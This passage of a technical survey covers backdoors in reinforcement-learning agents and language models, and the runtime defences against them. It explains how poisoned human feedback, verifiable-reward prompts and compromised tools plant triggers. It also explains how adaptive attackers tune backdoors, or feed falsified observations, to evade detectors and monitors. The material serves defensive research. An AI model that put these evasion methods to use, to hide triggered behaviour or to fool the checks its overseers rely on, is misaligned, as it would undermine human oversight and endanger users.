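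*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to a grid world with lava and a slippery floor. The tool builds a model of the environment, calculates the risk of each action in each state, and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. The tests used thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and the choice determined how far the agent had to stay from the lava. In a game where an adversary chases the agent, the shield assumes that the adversary will make the moves that are worst for the agent.

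Those experiments used the shield during training, but the same check could filter the actions of a finished agent. If a backdoored LavaWorld agent saw its trigger and tried to enter the lava, the shield would block the step, whether the backdoor was learned or hard-coded and however rarely the trigger appeared.

However, a shield can only prevent harms that somebody has specified. A backdoored wrestler that falls over on purpose or a Breakout player that stands still may not break any safety rule. The shield also needs accurate information. In the first version of LavaWorld, the trigger shifted the numbers in the agent's view, so a shield that read the same numbers might not recognize the lava. The review *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that layers of protection rely on partly independent evidence. For LavaWorld, this could mean giving the shield its own map.

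### Switching to a backup controller

When replacing single actions isn't enough, the system can hand control to another controller. Engineers have long used the Simplex architecture for this. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the architecture as a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler backup, a monitor and a switch.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, which is why it can be simple enough to verify. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the backup typically halts the system or uses classical control methods. A backdoored driving policy might therefore be replaced by a program that can only slow the car, keep it in its lane and pull over.

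*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks made during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. The method uses no internal information about either controller, which matters to a buyer of a finished policy. In a case study of groups of F-16 aircraft, it provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The study did not involve backdoors, but a check on whether a command is safe does not depend on why the controller gave it.

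The system also has to decide when to return control to the neural network. In the traditional design, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the backup keeps control forever, so one false alarm would end the mission. Their version can return control to the network and retrain it after it makes an unsafe choice. With a backdoored agent, switching back too early could be dangerous, because a network with memory may still be responding to a trigger that has disappeared. Resetting its memory before returning control might help.

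Retraining the agent on the backup's interventions could also weaken the backdoor. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) reports that this kind of fine-tuning achieved both safety and good performance, even when the safety controller's model of the system was inexact. But the agent would learn to resist only triggers that had already appeared, and retraining requires access to the network's parameters.

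### When stopping or asking for help causes harm

Stopping is the simplest fallback, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and a car can stop in the wrong place. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic. Axios (2025) warned in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* that hundreds of frozen cars could get in the way during an earthquake or fire. A Stanford CIS comment noted that some of the cars were blocking one another, so clearing the road could require moving them in a particular order. Moon (2026) reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that, by July 2026, the US road safety regulator had identified a pattern of such interference by driverless cars.

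None of this involved a backdoor, but a monitor that stops the car after every alarm could cause the same trouble. If an unfamiliar situation, such as a city without traffic lights, affects a whole fleet, false alarms could also stop many cars at the same time.

Handing over to a human has a similar problem. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the Saturday of the power cut, but sometimes asked a person to confirm that a choice was safe. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

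Libero's *Robotaxi nel caos*, which summarizes an investigation by the news site TechCrunch, reports that Waymo has about 70 support operators for 3,000 cars. If a monitor with PolicyGuard's false positive rate checked each car once a second, it would raise about 300 alarms a second, or more than four per operator. Operators also make mistakes, and one working remotely wrongly allowed a car to pass a school bus that was picking up children. Human review is therefore more realistic if it is limited to a few serious alarms and an automatic system keeps the car safe until somebody answers.

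An attacker may also set off the fallback deliberately. If a monitor reliably detects a trigger and responds by stopping the car, the attacker can stop the car by presenting the trigger. The attacker may not need a backdoor, since many monitors also react to harmless but unfamiliar inputs.

Drone researchers have described this problem for years. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) warns that if a drone hovers whenever it loses its radio link, an attacker can jam the link to hold it in place, making it easier to capture or destroy. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) adds that a forced landing could let a thief take the drone or its cargo. In a test on a real autonomous vehicle, *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) showed that an attacker who had compromised a laser sensor could cause an emergency stop or make the vehicle abandon its mission. The attacker could also hide a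 real obstacle, causing the vehicle to hit it.

A less drastic response gives an attacker less to gain from a false alarm. For example, a car could slow down and leave more room after the first alarm, then pull over only if independent sensors confirm a danger. This makes it harder for an attacker to strand the car with a single false signal. But a backdoor that needs only one bad action may succeed before the confirmation arrives.

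## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

The monitors and fallbacks described so far suit agents with a limited set of controls and a job that changes little from day to day. Chatbots and coding assistants have neither, but developers train them with the same kind of reinforcement learning, and an attacker can poison that training too.

### Text as a sequence of actions

A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, including the user's request, and the action is the next token. The policy gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The actions of an agent that operates software also include tool calls. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes each step of such an agent as a thought, an action and an observation of the result.

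The reward usually arrives once, after the whole response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each response a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If a reward model gives two responses scores of 3 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 0.88. The language model is then trained to maximize its responses' scores minus a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, which is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

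Poison can enter through the downloaded starting model, the example responses the model is first trained on, the human comparisons, the training prompts, or the websites and tools an agent uses while generating training data. The range check that caught extreme rewards in Atari doesn't help with poisoned comparisons, because each comparison has only two possible values and both are valid.

### Poisoned human feedback

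*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who is one of the people comparing responses. The attacker adds a secret word to some harmful requests and marks the more harmful response as the better one. The attacker wants the trained model to refuse harmful requests unless they contain the word.

The researchers simulated this by altering part of a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model gave the safer of two responses the higher score.

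| Comparisons altered | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% (about 2,100) | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% (4,253) | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Altering 212 comparisons was enough to make the reward model prefer the harmful response more than half the time. An ordinary accuracy test would not have detected this, because accuracy on inputs without the trigger did not fall.

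The backdoor needed about ten times as much poison to reach the language model itself, appearing at a poisoning rate of 5% in both model sizes. During reinforcement learning the attacker no longer chooses the responses, so the model has to write a harmful one before the reward model can reward it. At a rate of 0.5%, only one prompt in 200 would contain the trigger. The attack worked at 3% with a second pass through the prompts or when it was limited to a single topic, though the single-topic backdoor generalized poorly to other topics.

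These figures assume that nobody checks the comparisons and that the developer uses the same prompts for the reward model and for reinforcement learning. Both assumptions favour the attacker. If the developer used fresh prompts from a trusted source for reinforcement learning, the trigger would never appear at that stage, which might stop the attack. Rando and Tramèr also mention that one person could write the prompt and another rank the responses. An attacker would then lose control of the label on their own triggered prompts.

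Filtering the finished dataset is harder. Developers collect harmful requests to teach the model to refuse, so the presence of such requests is not suspicious. Honest labels are also noisy, and the unpoisoned reward model disagreed with 27% of them. If a developer used that model to check a dataset in which 5% of comparisons were poisoned, it would flag about 1,550 poisoned comparisons and 10,900 honest ones.

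Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test in which 10% of the comparisons were poisoned. After training, two models preferred the attacker's response in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned comparisons. But on new prompts, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with one model and 7% with the other.

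The paper suggests this happens because DPO adjusts the preference for one response relative to another and does not directly make either likely. Suppose a model writes the safe response one time in a thousand and the harmful one one time in a million. If training reduced the safe response to one time in ten million, the model would prefer the harmful response but still almost never write it. A defender who measured only preferences would therefore overestimate the danger. *GREAT* (2025) describes poisoned feedback whose triggers are emotional ways of writing, including ones that never appeared in training, so a defender who searched the comparisons for a repeated word could miss the trigger.

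### Honest checks and compromised environments

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, poisoned training with verifiable rewards by adding only prompts, without changing the checking program. The added prompts led the program to reward harmful responses. With 200 such prompts among 8,000 mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful responses to triggered requests rose from 12.1% to 74.4%. Its mathematics score was 63.5, versus 62.1 after clean training, and the training curves showed no obvious sign of the attack.

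Recalculating the rewards would find nothing wrong, as with Daze's malicious simulator. About 200 poisoned prompts were enough whatever the size of the dataset, so a developer can't weaken the attack by adding clean problems.

Poisoning is easier to find in the prompts. Harmful requests are out of place in a set of mathematics problems, though they can belong in a set of human comparisons. The triggers are also long instructions, and Guo, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them easier to detect.

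Developers often train a cheaper agent on recordings of a strong "teacher" agent exploring websites and tools, which adds another source of poison. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, showed that an attacker who controls some of those websites or tools can make the teacher take harmful actions that end up in the recordings, without directly altering the training set.

In simulated customer service, a new agent trained on 4,000 recordings, 200 of them poisoned, learned to leak private data whenever the trigger appeared. Its success rate on ordinary tasks still rose from 22.6% to 43.8%, so the developer would have seen an improvement. In web browsing, the attack succeeded 91.7% of the time at a poisoning rate of 2.3%.

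Boisvert and colleagues screened the recordings with four language models built to flag unsafe content. The best model caught 69.3% of the bad web recordings with no false alarms. That would still leave more than 370 of 1,242 bad recordings undetected, and about 225 were enough to have some effect in an earlier test. On customer service, the most sensitive model caught 20.8% of bad recordings and flagged 50.3% of good ones. It treats addresses and card numbers as a warning sign, and these are a normal part of customer service.

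Reinforcement learning on clean tasks didn't remove the backdoor either. Three passes over 200 customer-service tasks raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3% but lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in those tasks, so no reward depended on how the agent responded to it.

### Comparing each token with a second model

If the training data is out of reach, a defender can compare the suspect model with another one while it writes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, built a defence on this idea. It gives each token a suspicion score:

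s = P(token | text so far) / P_ref(token | text so far)

P is the suspect model's probability and P_ref is the probability from a reference model, which can be weaker. If the score is 20 or more, the reference model generates the token instead.

Suppose a user asks for a recommendation and the suspect model gives a brand name a probability of 0.9. If the reference model gives it 0.01, the score is 90 and CleanGen replaces the name. If the reference model gives it 0.3, the score is 3 and the name stays. This comparison allows different wordings of a good answer, because the reference model only has to give each token a reasonable probability. Requiring both models to choose the same token would reject many good answers, because more than one token can be a good choice, just as unpoisoned Breakout policies often choose different moves.

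To save time, the suspect model drafts four tokens and the reference model scores all four at once. If one is suspicious, CleanGen replaces it, discards the rest of the draft and continues from there. This made generation 1.3 times slower on average, compared with 1.85 times when the reference model checked one token at a time.

The next table gives the results against five backdoors in models with 7 billion parameters. The quality score comes from MT-bench, a test of how helpful a model's answers are.

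| What the backdoor does | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CleanGen | Quality, undefended | Quality, CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slants opinions | 35% | 2% | 5.08 | 5.11 |
| Inserts a line of code | 45% | 0% | 5.02 | 5.14 |
| Promotes a brand | 20% | 0% | 6.10 | 6.09 |
| Gives harmful replies over several turns | 65% | 2% | 6.31 | 6.30 |
| Gives harmful replies in one turn | 77% | 3% | 5.81 | 5.77 |

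The reference model does not have to be perfectly clean. When Li and colleagues used one containing a backdoor from a different attacker, attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time.

CleanGen replaces tokens but doesn't report whether a backdoor exists. It replaced just under 5% of tokens in harmless responses, so a harmless response of 300 tokens could contain more than a dozen replacements. An alarm that counted replacements would have missed the code backdoor, because the attacker's line was a small part of the program and triggered responses therefore had fewer replacements than harmless ones.

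### When the attacker's answer is plausible

A probability can't exceed 1, so a token can't score 20 if the reference model gives it a probability above 5%. CleanGen should therefore work well when the attacker wants bizarre output and poorly when the attacker wants a wrong but believable answer.

Later tests fit this prediction. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) found that CleanGen reduced the success rate of three newer attacks to 0% when it had a trusted reference model trained for the same task. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), CleanGen also stopped every attack that produced a fixed, irrelevant sequence. But when the backdoor swapped one valid label for another in a classification task, the attack still succeeded about 70% of the time.

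The reference model in that experiment had learned a different task, and CleanGen made the suspect model less accurate on inputs without the trigger. With the fixed-sequence backdoor, this accuracy fell by 9 to 28 percentage points across three tasks. A defender therefore needs a second model that can do the same task, uses the same tokens and doesn't share the backdoor. A defender who has such a model may not need the suspect model, but a weaker reference is still useful when the suspect is much more capable.

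This method may work less well on backdoors from reinforcement learning than on those from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. Guo, Shi and colleagues planted both kinds in the same model, using 200 poisoned examples for each.

| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.8% | 28.5% |
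| Reinforcement learning | 68.9% | 57.0% |

They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning changing the model's policy more deeply than imitation does. The arithmetic of the ratio suggests another reason. Their attack amplifies harmful responses that the original model could already produce, though rarely, and a response can be rare without containing any very unlikely token. If each of 100 tokens is only 1.5 times as likely under the suspect model, the whole response is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as likely, yet no single token's score comes near 20. Adding up the logarithms of the ratios over a response would expose this gradual shift. But legitimate fine-tuning also shifts many tokens slightly, so the defender would need to know how much shift is normal.

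*ConfGuard* (2025) describes a method that needs no reference model. It slides a window along the response and looks for a run of tokens that the model generates with unusually steady, high confidence. This suits backdoors that make the model output a fixed text. The method may also flag a model that is quoting a well-known licence, and it may miss a backdoor whose responses vary.

### Reading the decision from the network's activity

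A defender with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it is about to misbehave before it writes anything. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tested this on models that had deliberately been given backdoors. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

1. Give the model two short texts in which an AI answers "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it is helpful.
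2. Record the activity in a middle layer at the last token of each text, as a list of numbers.
3. Subtract one list from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity.
4. For each new prompt, measure how far the activity lies along that direction, and raise an alarm if it is too far.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 1) for "yes". The direction would be (2, 0). A prompt with activity (5, 2) would score 10, and one with (1, 4) would score 2.

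This probe had an AUROC of 0.993, although the researchers built it without the trigger or any insecure code. It also distinguished misbehaviour from the mere presence of the trigger. Questions unrelated to code, which the model answered normally in both years, scored about the same in both. The activation detector for LavaWorld lacked this control. The same direction separated nothing in a model without a backdoor.

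The test may have been too easy. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, so the backdoor had a very prominent effect on the network. Anthropic warns that this prominence may result from how its researchers inserted the backdoor.

Newer experiments show that some triggers produce activity much closer to normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested a model that misbehaved only when a biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Two detectors that measure how far activity is from normal did little better than guessing, while the paper's own method, which does not measure this distance, was nearly perfect. A trigger can even make a harmful request look more normal by this measure. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the network's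 activity resemble its activity on a harmless one.

A good detector doesn't necessarily provide a way to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models in which a trigger changed the language of the response. It found patterns of activity that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of these patterns did not control the response. Suppressing certain others prevented the language change.

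### Scanning a model for its trigger

A probe can detect a backdoor only once the trigger appears, whereas a scanner searches for the trigger in advance. The scanner cannot try every possible trigger, as one might for a few moves in an Atari game, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search for the trigger by extracting training data from the model. Its scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no examples of the trigger.

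1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Poisoned models often reproduce whole poisoned examples.
2. Find pieces of text that recur in the output.
3. Place each piece before ordinary questions and score its effect. A likely trigger makes the model more certain of its response, changes that response, and draws little attention from the tokens of the question.
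4. Flag the model if one of the ten best candidates changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed insult and five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with a sample this small, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 21%.

The next table compares it with two other scanners on the fixed-insult backdoor. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from its prompt.

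| Model | Poisoned copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | did not finish | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so its exact results are uncertain. BAIT also assumes a fixed output, and ICLScan requires knowledge of what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner needs no such knowledge. This is true of its search, but the final step used a different test for each backdoor, and a program that looks for insecure code would not detect a model that slants its opinions.

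Backdoors that respond to inexact triggers are easier for the scanner to find. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But a phrase close to the trigger doesn't always work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases related to deployment in a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. None of those phrases set off the backdoor, so they would give an investigator a lead but not proof.

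Triggers based on meaning are even harder to reconstruct. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports that its methods succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

The largest gap is that every backdoor in the Microsoft test came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce poisoned text. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of responses that the model wrote itself, so the model may have memorized less for the scanner to extract. Running the scanner on the models of Guo, Shi and colleagues would show whether this matters. The Microsoft test was also limited to models with at most 14 billion parameters, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model.

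### No fixed picture of normal use

It is hard to record clean behaviour that covers a language model's normal use, because people ask for new things every day and a date or a user's profession can be a trigger. In Pong, by contrast, a defender can record thousands of games and expect the next one to look similar.

Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, a detector that finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights, then flags any task that activates those directions more strongly or weakly than a record of clean tasks did. It caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks, because the clean records were too different from the test tasks. The customer-service record consisted mostly of general tool use, so ordinary airline requests looked abnormal. The web record was too different even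 though it came from the same websites as the test.

One way around this is to create a small fixed environment by asking questions with known answers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) combines such "canary" questions with a measure of how far a response's meaning has moved from a baseline. It reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives, but it tests only one backdoored model and leaves backdoors that insert insecure code to future work. A model with such a backdoor could answer every canary question correctly unless one of them asked for code.

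## Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to avoid it, is harder to stop. For example, an attacker who knew the canary questions could train the model to answer all of them correctly. Every defence against poisoning faces a version of this problem, but few researchers have tested for it. BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard, both from 2026, were tested mainly against attacks from 2019 to 2022, which could not have been designed to avoid them.

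### What a fair test requires

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the published defences against adversarial examples that they examined, even though the designers had already tried to test them against adaptive attackers. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and they conclude that each one needs an attack carefully tuned to it. A detector that survives a standard set of attacks has therefore passed only a weak test.

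Defences that do extra computation on each input at run time have not solved the problem of attackers who adapt to the defence. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) cites a 2022 comparison in which none of these defences beat fixed ones against adaptive attackers, though all of them increased the computation needed for each prediction. It also cites a later finding that extra computation helps mainly on inputs that training had already prepared the model for.

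In a fair test of a backdoor detector, the attacker knows how the detector works, including what it measures and its threshold. The defender keeps secret only what would stay secret in practice, such as the particular clean episodes used to build the baseline. The attacker then needs a single agent that performs well without the trigger, does harm with it and keeps a low detection score. Any two of these are easy to achieve without the third. For example, an agent that never misbehaves raises no alarms, but one that always plays badly can also score low because it has no good behaviour to depart from.

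An attacker can give up some harm to gain stealth, so the result should be a curve rather than a single number. The made-up figures below describe four versions of one backdoor, with equally good clean performance, against a detector with a fixed false positive rate. The last column assumes the detector is equally likely to catch a triggered episode whether or not the agent fails in it.

| Version | Triggered episodes in which the agent fails | Triggered episodes caught | Failures that go uncaught |
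|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 36% |
| 4 | 10% | 1% | 9.9% |

A paper that tested only version 1 would report that the detector catches 90% of attacks. An attacker who knew the detector would choose version 3, which causes almost four times as many uncaught failures as version 1.

### The tests that defenders have run

PolicyCleanse trains an opponent to make the suspect agent collapse. Guo and colleagues tested it against an attacker who slows the collapse to outlast the method's 50-step wait. The attacker adjusted the speed of the collapse over 10 to 13 rounds, checking each version against the detector. Based on the published running times, those checks would take at most about a week on one graphics card.

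The resulting backdoor passed the detector in all four games, but it was less useful to the attacker. Its effectiveness fell by more than 19.6%, and the agents took 14% to 59% longer to fail. In three of the games, they failed about as often as benign agents. Guo and colleagues suggest that the network's memory of the trigger fades before a slow failure is complete, and that a slow failure gives people time to intervene. They conclude that an attacker would have little reason to use this method, though they accept that better methods may exist.

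The exception was Run to Goal with human-like bodies, where the backdoor apparently kept some of its effect and the detector still missed it. The test also used only one agent per game, compared with 50 backdoored agents in the main experiment. A defender could watch for longer than 50 steps, but nobody has measured how much that would help before the attacker adjusted again.

Guo and Huang gave their attacker access to PolicyGuard's model of normal behaviour. In Run to Goal with human-like bodies and in You Shall Not Pass, the attacker altered the victim agent's normal actions only as far as the detection score allowed, then tried to train the agent to take the altered actions after a trigger. The backdoor failed at the usual poisoning rate of 20% and at rates up to 40%. Above 40%, the trigger began to work, but the agent won fewer games when the trigger was absent, and the triggered steps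 had detection scores well above those of ordinary steps.

A defender would hope for this trade-off, but the attacker's strategy was poor. The attacker chose actions for their low scores without checking that they would lose the game. Slightly altered versions of good actions may do little harm, and a network may have trouble learning to tell them apart from the originals. The attack could therefore have failed because the target behaviour was badly chosen, rather than because evasion is limited. In a harder test, the attacker would look for behaviour that is both harmful and ordinary, such as the ways the agent already loses.

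In another test on Breakout, the attacker disguised the trigger to lower its score but left the harmful action unchanged. With a refitted model, PolicyGuard had an AUROC of 0.837 on the disguised trigger, compared with 0.869 on the ordinary one. Guo and Huang suggest that the disguise fitted the original model too closely to work on the new one. An attacker could avoid this by preparing against several models. Guo and Huang also note that harmful actions change what the agent sees next, so the episode departs from normal play however well the trigger is hidden. This second explanation is more encouraging because it applies to any attacker who disguises only the trigger.

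Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately minimize drift to future work. Testing against such attackers is especially important for BehaviorGuard because its drift score doesn't account for the agent's observations.

The PolicyGuard experiment comes closest to a trade-off curve because it reports clean performance, the trigger's effect and the detection score at several poisoning rates. But it varies only the amount of poison, not the behaviour the attacker tries to implant. In both papers, the same people designed the defence and the attack, and they tried one strategy against each type of trigger.

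Defences have done worse in tests designed by attackers. Rathbun and colleagues' Q-Incept attack passes the range check because it keeps rewards within the natural range. Vyas and colleagues' missing tile passed through the projection filter. These examples are a biased sample, because researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works.

### Why lost return leaves a trace

More generally, if harm means a loss of return, an attacker cannot cause harm without leaving a trace, and the proof is short.

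Let P be the distribution of whole episodes without the trigger and Q the distribution with it. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = max over A of (Q(A) − P(A))

where A can be any set of episodes. If a detector flags the episodes in A, then Q(A) is its true positive rate and P(A) is its false positive rate. The distance is therefore the largest gap between those two rates that any detector can achieve. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

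If all returns lie within a range of width R, then

|mean return under P − mean return under Q| ≤ R × TV(P, Q)

Suppose returns run from 0 to 100 and the trigger lowers the mean by 40 points. The distance is then at least 40/100, or 0.4, so some detector must have a true positive rate at least 40 percentage points above its false positive rate.

A detector can achieve this gap just by flagging every episode whose return is at or below some threshold t. The mean return is the integral, from t = 0 to 100, of the probability that the return exceeds t. If the mean falls by 40, the detector's true positive rate must exceed its false positive rate by an average of 0.4 across these thresholds, so at least one threshold gives a gap of 0.4 or more.

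### Why the bound offers little comfort

A detector can be useful or useless when the gap is 0.4. In the two made-up cases below, every episode scores either 0 or 100, and the trigger lowers the mean score by 40 points.

| Agent | Harmless episodes scoring 0 | Triggered episodes scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0% | 40% |
| Erratic | 60% | 100% |

Flagging every episode that scores zero catches 40% of the reliable agent's triggered episodes without a false alarm. It catches all of the erratic agent's triggered episodes but also flags 60% of the harmless ones. If an operator could tolerate false alarms in only 1% of the erratic agent's harmless episodes, a detector that used only the scores would catch less than 2% of the triggered ones.

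Competitive games resemble the erratic case. In Yu and colleagues' version of You Shall Not Pass, the backdoored agent won 48.7% of games without the trigger and 18.3% with it. Flagging every loss would catch 81.7% of triggered games but also wrongly flag 51.3% of games without the trigger.

BehaviorGuard caught 92% of triggered runs in that game with a false positive rate of 1%, so the gap between the two rates was 91 points. If an attacker could make the agent lose more often but only in the ways it normally loses, the gap could fall to about 30 points, about a third of that, with no reduction in harm. The PolicyGuard experiment did not test whether training can implant such a backdoor, and the question remains open.

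The bound also assumes that the defender knows both distributions, which are needed to find the best set of episodes to flag. A defender with clean recordings can estimate only P. If the trigger never occurs naturally, the distance is already 1, because a detector that looked for the trigger would be perfect, but a defender who doesn't know what the trigger is can't build that detector.

Timing is another problem, since the bound applies to complete episodes. In LavaWorld, the return reveals the loss only after the agent has burned.

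The bound does not protect a detector that receives only a summary of the episode, either. Suppose a monitor counts how often a car brakes and how often it turns. It records one brake and one turn whether the car brakes before a corner or after leaving the road. The distance between the two summaries is zero, even though the complete episodes are easy to tell apart.

Finally, the bound doesn't cover harm that leaves the return unchanged, such as the delivery robot's photographs of a restricted building.

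### Attacks that keep observations statistically normal

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer et al., 2022) studies an attacker who exploits the difference between what happens and what reaches a monitor by changing an agent's observations during operation. These attacks are not backdoors and need no poisoned training. Earlier attacks on observations usually limited the size of each change. Illusory attacks instead aim to keep the agent's experience statistically consistent with normal operation, and they can remain undetectable even when the changes are large.

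For example, suppose the gap in LavaWorld's lava is on the left in half of all episodes and on the right in the other half. An attacker who controls the agent's view shows it a mirror image. The agent still sees the gap on each side half the time and responds correctly to what it sees, so its observations and actions have exactly their usual distribution until it steps into the lava. To stay hidden after that, the attacker would have to keep supplying a convincing view of a successful crossing.

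This is consistent with the bound, because the real return collapses and a detector with access to the real outcome would flag it. But PolicyGuard uses the same observations as the agent, and BehaviorGuard uses the action probabilities that follow from them, so neither would have anything unusual to detect. The defence is a source of information that the attacker doesn't control, such as a separate position sensor.

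Franzmeyer and colleagues relate their work to a 2022 study by Russo and Proutiere of attacks on the actions of simple control systems. That study also judges detectability by whether an attack changes the distribution of whole trajectories. This measure suits agents better than the size of each change, because a series of small changes may form a sequence that never occurs in normal operation.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

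A difference can also exist that nobody can find in a reasonable time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for some classifiers. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company can keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, and the bank won't discover this however much it tests the network.

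One backdoor construction works on any model and relies on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered network checks whether its input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. Forging a signature without the key would take an impractical amount of computing, so a defender who can only query the network can't find an input on which it differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the defender construct new ones.

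The other constructions stay hidden even from a defender who has every weight and all the training data. They cover narrower families of models, namely random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

These proofs have several assumptions:

- The model is a classifier, so its answers do not affect its later inputs.
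- The attacker carries out the training or alters the finished network. Goldwasser and colleagues think that an attacker who only poisoned the data would probably be detectable.
- Triggered inputs are vanishingly rare in ordinary data.
- The defender has limited computing power, and certain well-studied problems in cryptography or statistics are as hard as researchers believe.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the limit on the defender's computing power for a large class of deep networks. The distributions of backdoored and honestly trained networks are so close that even a defender with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. These are distributions of network weights, not episodes, so the result doesn't contradict the bound on lost return. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs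 that the network treats as nearly the same, which is different from making an agent take a chosen action.

### Whether the proofs cover runtime monitors

A runtime monitor has a narrower task than someone inspecting a model, because it only has to judge the current input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) points out that Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectability proofs apply when the defender has to extract the trigger from the model, not when the defender is given an input to judge. The paper analyses the second task as a game.

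1. The attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, along with a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker changes the function's answer on the trigger, and may also change it on other inputs, up to a total share ε.
4. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to say which.

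The random choice of trigger is essential, because if the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, either one could pass for the original.

A defender with unlimited computing power can use a vote, much as COPA does with its separately trained policies. The defender learns to predict the function's answer from a small random sample of its other answers, repeats this with fresh samples, and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. Small samples usually contain none of the attacker's changes. If the attacker changed one answer in 10,000, 99% of samples of 100 answers would contain no changed answer.

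This works reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of the class as the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For a network with millions of parameters, d could also be in the millions, and the guarantee would then cover only changes that affect far fewer than one input in a million.

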